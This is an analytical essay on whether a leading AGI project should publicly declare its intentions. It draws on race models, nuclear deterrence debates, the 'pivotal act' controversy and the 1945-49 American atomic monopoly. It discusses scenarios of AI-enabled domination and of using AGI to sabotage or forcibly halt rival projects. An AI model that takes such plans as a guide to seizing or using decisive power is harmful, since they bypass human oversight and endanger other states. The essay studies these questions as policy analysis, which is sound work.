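# Should a dominant AGI project publicly declare how it will use its power?

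## What decisive capabilities and declared intentions are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually refers to AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and governments have begun to treat it as a matter of national security. A project that built it well before anyone else might gain powers that no rival could resist. A declaration of intentions is such a project's public statement of what it will and will not do with those powers.

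Suppose a company expects, based on its unreleased models, to be a year ahead of everyone else by next spring. Its systems already do much of the research for their successors, so its managers think the lead will grow. They must decide what to tell the world about their plans. They could promise to give away a fixed share of the profits, to keep the technology from being used to attack another country, and to let an outside body overrule them. They could promise one of these things and stay quiet about the rest. Or they could say nothing until they have the lead, and decide then. A government with an army and its own AI programme would face the same choice.

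### Decisive strategic advantage

The case is serious because the lead might be large enough to settle every later dispute in the leader's favour. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes Bostrom's definition, "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination", and proposes a narrower one, in which the holder can effectively counter every move its opponents could make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes a third definition from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates, in which a state has the advantage if it can indefinitely secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power".

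Coates's condition about time is demanding, since a country that could win any war this year but not next year would fail it. How long the lead lasts also affects how much reassurance other states need. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect to catch up with the leader need to trust it only until then.

Decisive capabilities are AI capabilities, or technologies developed with AI, that could give their holder such an advantage. Patell and Guest mention new offensive or defensive weapons, devastating cyberattacks and very skilful influence operations. A weapon that AI helped to design counts even if it contains no AI.

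*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why some people expect the first developer of superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) to gain this kind of power. In their view, AI systems take over AI research, so progress speeds up and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then turns its systems to military research and production, and eventually can neutralise its opponents' defences cheaply and at little risk to itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the paper quotes, thinks that if progress accelerates fast enough, a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

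On this reasoning, a year's lead has no fixed value. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains that supremacy depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, so reaching a given level a week before a rival would not secure it. If progress is steady, a follower one year behind can do most of what the leader can, but if AI research has begun to accelerate, the same lead could matter far more.

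The main doubt concerns states with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence rests on a secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued on the podcast 80,000 Hours in March 2026 that as long as this ability survives, a lead in AI will not let one nuclear power completely dominate another. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States cannot dictate to Russia on matters the Russian government considers vital, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war.

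Winter-Levy and Lalwani see three ways to eliminate a rival's ability to launch a second strike. An attacker could find and destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks through which leaders order a launch, or build missile defences good enough to remove the threat of retaliation. Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. AI might help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender can respond with jamming and decoys. A single submarine that escapes could carry as many as 200 warheads. The written summary of the interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, says that if an attack destroyed 95% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal, the remaining 5%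 could still do vast damage to the United States.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues instead that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm its rivals without suffering devastating retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes possible means, including autonomous weapons that knock out command centres and AI-based intelligence work that locates missiles and submarines. Defenders may also be too slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If AI sharply accelerated science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than shipyards could fix them.

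Much of this disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani assume for most of their argument that rivals have time to respond, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff could "really change the calculus". Their argument is therefore stronger against a lead that builds up over years than against one that opens within months. It also applies only to nuclear-armed states. Most countries have no second-strike capability, so a project that could never dominate Russia or China might still be able to dominate those countries.

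*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises a more general reservation. A state that builds AGI still has to turn it into wealth, military power and influence, at a cost that compares well with other methods, and it may sometimes fail. According to Patell and Guest, Coates also thinks a decisive advantage is unlikely, for technical reasons. But they add that a government may attack first if it merely believes it is about to become helpless. The leader therefore has a reason to consider what it tells other states, even if a decisive advantage turns out to be impossible.

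### Who could be the dominant project

A dominant project is a company, state or coalition that holds decisive capabilities alone, or is about to. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes two of the routes to this position. In its "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies keep leading under limited regulation. In its "US National Project" scenario, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Amadori and colleagues report hopes for a third route, in which a coalition of democracies aligned with the United States wins and then presses other countries into a non-proliferation regime.

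A company acting alone would have trouble turning an economic lead into supremacy. In the comments under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times as productive. He thought someone was more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing the world's resources. He made an exception for a very fast jump in capability that took most of the world by surprise.

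In practice, a company and its government may not stay separate. Patell and Guest note that the US Department of Defense has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, and that the government could buy strategic capabilities from firms that stay formally independent. Foreign governments may not distinguish between the two at all. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's success as an extension of American state power. A company can declare that it will not help attack another country, but the attack would presumably come from a government, and the declaration is worth little if that government can buy or take over the company's systems.

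### Intentions and other kinds of openness

AI developers disclose many things besides their intentions, and arguments about one kind of disclosure often do not apply to another. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) lists nine things a project can be open about: its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, expectations, goals, plans and governance structure.

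Science, source code and data help other people build the same system. Bostrom's main worry about releasing science and code was that it would make the race closer, so that a leading project could no longer risk pausing near the end to add safeguards. He thought sharing safety techniques was unambiguously good, as long as not too much else leaked with them. Capabilities are what a project's systems can do now, and expectations are what the project thinks they will do later. Openness about these lets governments and the public prepare, though in some models it also makes the race worse.

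A declaration of intentions covers the remaining topics: the project's goals, its plans for achieving them, and its governance, meaning who inside the project makes decisions. Bostrom generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, mainly because it should favour projects whose goals many people find attractive.

A project can declare its intentions without revealing much else. It could publish detailed rules for the use of its systems while keeping its code, data and latest test results secret. However, a company that promises never to disable another country's missile forces also reveals that it thinks it might become able to do so.

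### Forecasts, aims, promises and binding commitments

A project that is open about its goals tells people what it wants now, but openness doesn't oblige it to keep those goals. Bostrom made a similar point about openness in general, arguing that a policy a developer can reverse is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI. It is therefore worth asking how far any public statement binds the project that makes it.

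A forecast does not commit the speaker to anything. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If that turned out false, Anthropic would not have broken a promise. The prediction also leaves open what the winners would do with their lead.

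A stated aim commits the speaker a little further. Safe Superintelligence Inc., which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". If the company started selling advertising software, people could fairly say it had abandoned this aim. But they could not object on those grounds to any particular use of the superintelligence, since the aim does not mention one.

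Someone who makes a promise gives up a choice. Patell and Guest suggest that the US government could publicly promise that, if it obtains powerful AI, it will not use it in ways that undermine other countries' sovereignty. Anyone could later compare the government's conduct with its promise and hold a breach against it. The problem of credibility is whether that would matter to a government that no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

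A binding commitment has something besides the speaker's word behind it, such as a law or treaty that somebody else can enforce, or a technical limit that the speaker cannot easily remove. Patell and Guest discuss mechanisms built into AI chips that could prevent a system from having capabilities particularly useful for overpowering another state, though the technology may need several more years of development. They call a step of this kind a foreclosure guarantee if it makes later abuse very difficult or impossible, and not merely disadvantageous.

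The same statement can be a promise or a binding constraint, depending on what enforces it. A developer might write respect for national sovereignty into its model specification, the document that states how it intends its AI system to behave. If the developer can delete the passage whenever it likes, the passage is at most a promise. It would bind the developer if the law forbade deleting it, or if training made every system reliably refuse to help with a conquest. Developers cannot yet train systems to refuse that reliably.

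### What a declaration covers and who hears it

Most proposals for a declaration cover one or more of three subjects: sharing the benefits, not using the advantage against other states, and limiting the project's own power.

Benefit sharing could mean giving others money, or access to the technology and its products, such as new medicines. Restraint concerns the treatment of other states, and Patell and Guest use the word narrowly. A restrained United States would not threaten its adversaries' survival even if it easily could, but it might still outgrow them economically or pressure them in lesser disputes. Limits on the project's own power apply to the people in charge of it. Barnett and Scher include authoritarian power grabs among the failures a US national project would have to avoid. Promises to foreigners don't prevent these, because a government could leave every other country in peace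 and still use its AI to make itself impossible to vote out.

Aschenbrenner's proposal, as Amadori and colleagues quote it, combines two of these subjects. The United States would guarantee China and other adversaries that it would not interfere in their affairs and would give them a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would accept a non-proliferation regime. But Aschenbrenner would make this offer only once the United States was clearly going to win. The managers in the opening example have to decide whether to declare their intentions before that point.

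Rival states and companies want to know whether they will survive the leader's success. Patell and Guest identify three things that a rival government may be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on the way to one, and whether the United States would want to use it to destroy that government. A declaration of intentions mainly addresses the third. It doesn't have to remove all doubt, because a modest gain in confidence may be enough to keep a government from starting a preventive war.

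The project's own citizens have different concerns, because they would live under whatever institution controlled the systems. They may also care little about promises to foreigners. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain by it. Most of humanity lives in countries that are neither leading nor close behind. These people cannot vote in the leading state, and most of them have no nuclear deterrent. A declaration written to calm one powerful rival could leave them out.

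### The position in December 2026

No project is currently dominant. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and no project has yet gained the uncatchable lead that Anthropic predicted in its pitch deck. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on Epoch's capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch also found that the frontier on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a project a year ahead of everyone at that pace would lead by about 14 points.

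A company or government that declares its intentions now does so without knowing whether it will ever be able to carry them out. It may not get a clear signal when it becomes able to. CNAS divides the future into phases, from the United States and China both pursuing AGI, through one of them having it alone, to both having it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI does not arrive in a single event and outsiders cannot observe its arrival.

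## Arguments for declaring intentions and for keeping them private

A project that declares its intentions gives others a chance to react. Investors and governments might support it more readily if they knew its aims. Rivals might feel less threatened, or they might become alarmed and attack. Most of the arguments for and against doing so depend on which of these reactions is more likely.

### How openness about goals could help

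The best-known case for declaring intentions starts from Bostrom's point that openness should favour projects with widely attractive goals. AI projects need researchers, money, hardware and the tolerance of governments. If the people who supply these things can see each project's goals, they can help the projects they like and refuse the others.

They have this influence only while a project needs them. A company whose AI systems had replaced most of its researchers would have little to fear from researchers who disliked its aims. The argument also depends on projects describing their aims truthfully, but a project with unpopular aims has a reason to publish more popular ones.

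Bostrom also thinks that openness about goals might build trust and reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A company that believes it will get nothing if a rival builds superintelligence first may skip some safety tests to win, even though this makes a catastrophe more likely. If the company expects to gain from the rival's success, it has less reason to take that risk and may even cooperate with the rival, or at least not work against it.

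A declaration is only one way to create this expectation. Bostrom also mentions joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration and companies owning shares in one another, perhaps with a neutral third party to monitor progress and settle disputes. Shares give the losing company more security than a declaration, because the company keeps a legal claim on the winner's profits even if the winner's managers change their minds.

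A project can declare its intentions without publishing its technology. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggests a compromise in which a developer publishes the code that specifies a system's objective but keeps secret the code that makes the system good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check whether the objective represents society's values, but the developer would have to explain separately who gives the system its orders.

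### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show how a rival's expectations could affect safety. They imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

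The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s, the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A safety level of 0.7, for example, means a 30% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

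Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The lead is the difference between them. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still finishing first. If it chooses safety level s, the follower can do one of two things:

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by taking fewer precautions. To make up for the lead, it must lower its own safety to just under s − lead. It then wins and expects about s − lead.

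The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − lead is no greater than s(1 − e). Expanding the right-hand side gives s − se, and cancelling s leaves the condition that se must be no greater than the lead. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore:

**leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity** (or 1, if the result is greater than 1)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, it produces these results:

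| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff from staying behind | Follower's payoff from overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match, so in each case the follower gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader tried to be any safer, it would lose the race. For example, with an enmity of 0.4 and a leader that insisted on total safety, the follower would get 0.6 by staying behind and almost 0.8 by overtaking.

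The enmity in this calculation is the follower's, so even a well-meaning leader has to cut its precautions if the follower dreads its victory. Declaring its intentions could therefore make the leader safer. If the leader convinces the follower that losing the race will be 60% as good as winning it, the follower's enmity falls to 0.4.

The follower also has to believe the promise. Suppose the leader makes an offer that would reduce enmity from 1 to 0.2 if the follower were sure of it, but the follower sees only a 50% chance that the leader will keep its word. The follower then values the leader's success at half of 0.8, or 0.4, which means an enmity of 0.6. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to about 0.33. Full belief would have raised it to 1, an improvement six times as large.

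These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out uncertain estimates of capability, levels of enmity that vary between teams, and how a race unfolds over time. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggested that safety work might make a system more effective, which would give teams a selfish reason to do it. Another wanted to add a government regulator. The model also does not let the follower sabotage or attack the leader, the danger that most concerns Patell and Guest. It counts only the racing teams' interests, although a disaster would affect everyone.

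### Why knowledge of capabilities can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about each other's capabilities. Their most surprising result is that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The table below uses their formulas to give the average chance of disaster for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

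| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, a team just behind the leader knows that a small cut in its precautions would win the race, so the leader has to make deep cuts to stay ahead. When nobody knows who is ahead, a team that cuts its precautions takes on a definite risk for a slightly better chance of winning.

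The results are averages and do not hold for every lead. If both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.6, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 even at an enmity of 1. With no information, both would choose 0.5. A project might therefore make the race safer by proving that it is far ahead, but proving a narrow lead would make the race more dangerous.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column of the table, whereas more knowledge of capabilities often increases it. This supports a project being open about its intentions and more careful about its test results. But the two are hard to separate, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

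### Promising before anyone knows who will win

A further argument for declaring early is that a promise to share is easier to make before one company is clearly ahead. Imagine two companies that are equally likely to win a prize worth 100, so each expects 50 on average. If each promises to give the loser 20, each still expects 50 (half of 80 plus half of 20), so the promise costs them nothing on average. Now suppose one company has become 95% likely to win. It expects 95 without the promise and 77 with it, so the same promise would cost it 18, and its managers would find it much harder to agree.

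*Superintelligence 28*, a post in the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports his argument that collaboration should start early, while the parties do not know who will benefit more from it. But few people yet recognise the project as important, so he suggests that people could meanwhile promote a "common good principle", which holds that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and follow widely shared ethical ideals.

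The case for early promises is stronger if the prize is enormous, because most people would gain far more by moving from no share of a vast fortune to a small share than from a small share to a large one. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* gives the example that 0.00001% of GDP might be enough to pay every human $40,000 a year. That would require an economy tens of millions of times larger than today's, so the figure is only illustrative. But the reasoning also applies to much smaller gains, and it is one of the ideas behind the windfall clause, an advance promise to give away part of any extremely large profits.

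This argument applies to the leading AI companies because they are still closely matched. It works less well for most countries, which already know they will not win and have nothing comparable to offer in return. They would depend on the leaders being generous or wanting to avoid making enemies.

The common good principle is also easy to endorse because it is vague. Two companies could both sign it while disagreeing about what benefits humanity and who should decide. It would reassure a rival more if it specified a share of the benefits or named a decision-maker, although signing it would then commit a company to more.

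### Reasons to stay silent

A company's promise not to disable another country's missiles might convince a foreign government that such an attack is possible and frighten it into striking first. The promise might also prompt the company's own government to intervene. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a state to see when and where to do so, which could make nationalisation more likely.

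How much a declaration reveals depends on what other governments already suspect. Patell and Guest point out that several American developers openly say they are trying to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks, which gives foreign governments reason to worry even without a declaration. A project can also make its promise conditional and publish it years before it has the capability. If every leading company adopted similar wording on the same day, a rival would learn little about any one of them. A project that waits until it is about to become dominant will reveal more, because people will ask why it is making the promise now.

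Projects may also regret promises when circumstances change. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, a 2022 post about stopping rival projects, imagined a team that has just built the first AGI. The AGI tells the team that a second project is one day behind and has failed to make its system safe. If the team had promised never to interfere with anyone else's computers, it would have to break its word or let the other project go ahead.

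A project may need flexibility in an emergency, which is a good reason to avoid absolute promises. It can instead set out exceptions in advance and say who may invoke them. But rivals will treat the promise as optional if the project alone decides when an exception applies, so an outside body would have to decide. Some loss of flexibility is also useful, because a promise that constrains a decent leader in an emergency may also constrain a ruthless successor. Patell and Guest observe that a state's leaders can change, and that the same leaders' aims can change as dominance comes within reach.

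Some secrecy has a military purpose. An enemy that cannot tell what would provoke a devastating response may avoid anything that might. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and the United States has long refused to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In 1948 the American government decided not to say publicly when it would use the atomic bomb.

Ambiguity of this kind helps a state that mainly needs to discourage attacks. A dominant project would also face the risk that others might attack because they expect it to destroy them anyway. A rival that expects this does not become safer by holding back, so more uncertainty about the project's intentions could make the rival more likely to attack. The project could promise not to threaten the survival of states that leave it alone, while staying vague about how it would respond to an attack.

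Rival governments might also use threats to extract promises. If they learn that the leader makes concessions whenever it fears war, they can threaten war again and ask for more. Patell and Guest discuss the related objection that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. They answer that restraint serves American interests, because a war with a near-equal power would do extreme harm even to the winner. During parts of the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning a nuclear war.

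That answer explains why a promise may be worth making, but it doesn't stop rivals from demanding another one. Promising early helps, because a promise published before anyone has threatened the project does not reward a threat. The project can announce at the same time that it will not improve its offer under pressure. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the 2022 post discussed a similar problem, in which dangerous AI systems might blackmail safe ones. One argued that sufficiently capable agents would not give in to blackmail, especially if they had time to make commitments beforehand. Human governments have been less consistent about refusing to give in.

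Finally, a project might lie about its intentions. Patell and Guest describe an aggressive state that feigns restraint until it has a decisive advantage and then does as it likes. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, similarly distrusts AI arms control, comparing it to Germany's implementation of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control. It argues that China, which is behind in some critical areas, gains if everyone else slows down.

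In the race model, the follower's behaviour depends on what it believes, so a false promise makes the leader's AI less likely to cause an accident, just as a true one would. But a false promise also helps a dishonest leader win and then abuse its power. Rivals can reduce that danger by keeping their defences in place until they have better evidence than the leader's word. A leader that declares nothing can still have bad intentions, so its silence would not protect them.

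For a project that is already far ahead, the risk of revealing a capability seems the most serious of these arguments. For a project that is not far ahead, this risk is mainly a reason to publish soon. The risk of unforeseen emergencies does not go away with time, and it affects what a project should promise more than whether it should promise anything.

### The argument over pivotal acts

All this assumes that the project has intentions other people could accept. Some people in the AI safety community have argued that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, because one of those projects would otherwise build an unsafe system and cause human extinction. Almost any rival would find this plan frightening. Its defenders call a single action like this, which moves humanity onto a safer path, a "pivotal act".

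Critch (2022), an AI safety researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a team does harm merely by intending to force its competitors to stop, long before it can do so. Critch lists several methods such a team might use: hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running media campaigns to get them closed down, or threatening them until they stop.

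A team with this plan must hire people who are comfortable with it or at least tolerate it. In Critch's view, these people will distrust other institutions, which will stop wanting to work with them. As the team grows, its members will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If they build a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them. Meanwhile, staff who leave will tell other companies about the plan. Those companies will fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will take more risks to finish first.

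Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that somebody may have to stop dangerous projects, but thinks it is a mistake to conclude that the leading company must do it alone. Before it reaches AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously, and these outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch also supports developing devices that could destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI companies aren't the ones planning to build them.

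The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The danger there is easier to understand than the danger from AI, and much less money is at stake. Wentworth accepted that pivotal act intentions would cause trouble, but thought Critch had failed to compare them with the alternative. He thought a team acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for other people's reactions.

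Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act without properly accounting for the fear and panic that would come before it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sided with Wentworth. He called Critch's proposal a fairytale about what would be unnecessary in a brighter world, and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first.

One commenter doubted that a company's secret intentions would make the race much worse, because companies already had plenty of reasons to race. Another asked what the winning team would do next. If it destroyed the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, every government would treat it as an enemy and rebuild the factories. To prevent this, the team might have to defeat the world's armies and take over the functions of government. An AI that could do that safely might be no easier to build than a fully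 trustworthy one, which would remove the supposed advantage of acting alone.

About a year later, Wentworth conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI capabilities research, though there was still no ban and he did not expect one. Neither side had evidence that could settle how likely governments were to act. Wentworth did not really dispute Critch's more modest claims about hiring, rumours and fear, but he thought the benefits of success outweighed those problems.

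### Publishing an alarming plan or changing it

A company whose managers agree with Wentworth could keep its plan secret, but if Critch is right about staff turnover, rivals will hear of it anyway. The version they hear will probably be a rumour that leaves out any conditions and limits the managers had in mind.

If the managers publish the plan, other people can look for mistakes in it. Bostrom suspects that developers find it easier to deceive themselves about the safety of their AI than about its capabilities, since they get more objective feedback about capabilities. He therefore sees particular value in outside views on risk. A company that intends to attack its competitors is relying on two such judgements about risk, that its own system is safe and that theirs are not.

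A vague description would give critics too little detail to evaluate. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up post from June 2022, Critch proposed that many companies and states could make the world safer together. One example was a far more secure internet with a network of devices that would shut down any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was less specific.

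Yudkowsky's questions are fair, and they apply to any plan for stopping AI projects worldwide. Publishing the answers would still not make a plan to attack competitors acceptable. The competitors would respond by protecting their hardware, hurrying to finish first, or asking their governments to intervene. A plan that can work only if its victims do not know about it fails once it is published, and some philosophers treat this as a sign that a plan is unjust. The managers also have a practical reason to worry, because dozens or hundreds of employees must keep the plan secret for years.

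Companies whose plans depend on surprise would usually do better to change them. Under Critch's approach, the company would demonstrate the danger and governments would decide whether to shut anything down. A commenter on the original post suggested a contract that companies could sign before any of them had built AGI. The first to succeed would agree to treat the others well, and the others would agree to stop their own attempts if it asked. Force would then be necessary only against companies that refused to sign or broke the agreement. The companies could publish the contract in full, since it does not depend on surprise.

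Some managers might still want to keep force as a last resort. They could publish the conditions under which they would use it, name the public authority that would have to approve it, and explain what they would do afterwards. They would not have to reveal which software flaws or weapons they had in mind. Rivals and governments might still be alarmed, but they could object or propose a better plan before the company was able to act.

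## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Its leaders told the world that the bomb threatened nobody, offered to share some of the science behind it, and proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority. They also secretly decided not to settle in advance when they would use the bomb. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period for lessons about AI. They consider it a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly on a new weapon seriously thought about giving it up.

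### The "sacred trust"

President Harry Truman gave a radio address on 9 August 1945, the day an American plane dropped the second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki. He called the bomb "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world", according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

Truman said more on 27 October, Navy Day, to perhaps a million people in New York's Central Park. Time magazine printed the main passage. American possession of the bomb was "no threat to any nation", he said, and the United States regarded it as "a sacred trust". He said other countries could be confident that Americans would honour this trust because they had seen the United States in two world wars and knew its love of peace. He hoped that nations would one day cooperate well enough to outlaw atomic weapons. Time reported that the speech did not move the crowd. Truman then reviewed 47 warships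 on the Hudson while more than 1,200 navy planes flew overhead.

The speech committed the United States to very little. In law, a trustee looks after property for somebody else, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. Truman named nobody who could object to how the United States used the bomb, and he didn't rule out any use of it. He also said in the speech that the United States would not recognise any government that a foreign power imposed by force. Soviet leaders could easily take that as criticism of their conduct in Eastern Europe.

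In September the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had suggested a more specific promise, in the form of a covenant with the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not develop atomic weapons, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the idea was poorly worked out, since it included no safeguards or punishments. But the Soviet government would at least have known what the United States had promised not to do.

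### The offer to share under safeguards

On 15 November Truman made a more definite offer with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King. The three countries would exchange basic science, and scientists, with any country that did the same (Truman Library, 1945). They would hold back the details of industrial production, because much the same methods produced atomic fuel for industry and for bombs. They promised to share these details too, "just as soon as effective enforceable safeguards" against military use could be devised. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission to plan the control of atomic energy in stages, each of which would build confidence for the next.

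This was a real promise with a public condition. But the safeguards had to be acceptable to all nations, so the United States could put off sharing for as long as it found them inadequate. The three leaders also conceded that safeguards alone could not stop a country bent on aggression from making bombs, so a Soviet official might reasonably have wondered whether any system would ever be good enough.

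The leaders declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on the new weapons. Truman had already told Congress in October, Time reported, that foreign researchers could eventually match American theoretical knowledge. Some of his advisers expected the monopoly to last much longer than these statements suggested. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the war, usually said the Soviets would need twenty years.

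The day after the joint declaration, Secretary of State James Byrnes called it "untrue in fact" that the United States was using the bomb as a diplomatic or military threat, according to a document hosted by the human rights group ICAAD. Zaidi and Dafoe give some reason to doubt his denial. Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line, and he accepted a cooperative plan in December after realising that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets.

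### The Baruch Plan

By the following spring a State Department committee had turned the offer into a detailed scheme, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on transparency and cooperation more than on immediate punishment. Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present an American plan at the United Nations, and Baruch made it tougher.

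Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. One of its first tasks would be to survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the whole system, including punishments, was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect violators.

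The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Zaidi and Dafoe describe both.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | A control system, including a survey of raw materials | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up at the end | Their owners destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
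| Violations | International punishment, with no veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |
| Supervision | An authority that owns or manages dangerous plants | Two committees under the Security Council, where the veto still applies |

The order mattered because either plan might collapse halfway. If Baruch's plan had failed after the survey, the United States would have learnt about Soviet uranium while keeping its own bombs and factories. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its raw materials, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Under Gromyko's plan the Americans would have taken most of the risk by destroying their bombs and then trusting the Soviet government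 to police itself.

Soviet leaders also objected that inspectors might identify targets for an American attack or weaken the regime's hold at home. A physicist who advised the Soviet delegation expected any control body to be American in practice. The newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that negotiations could not be fair while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce other countries into accepting the plan.

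Baruch told the United Nations that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it", meaning that the United States needed guarantees. But the Soviet government could have said the same about the American promise to disarm at the end of the process.

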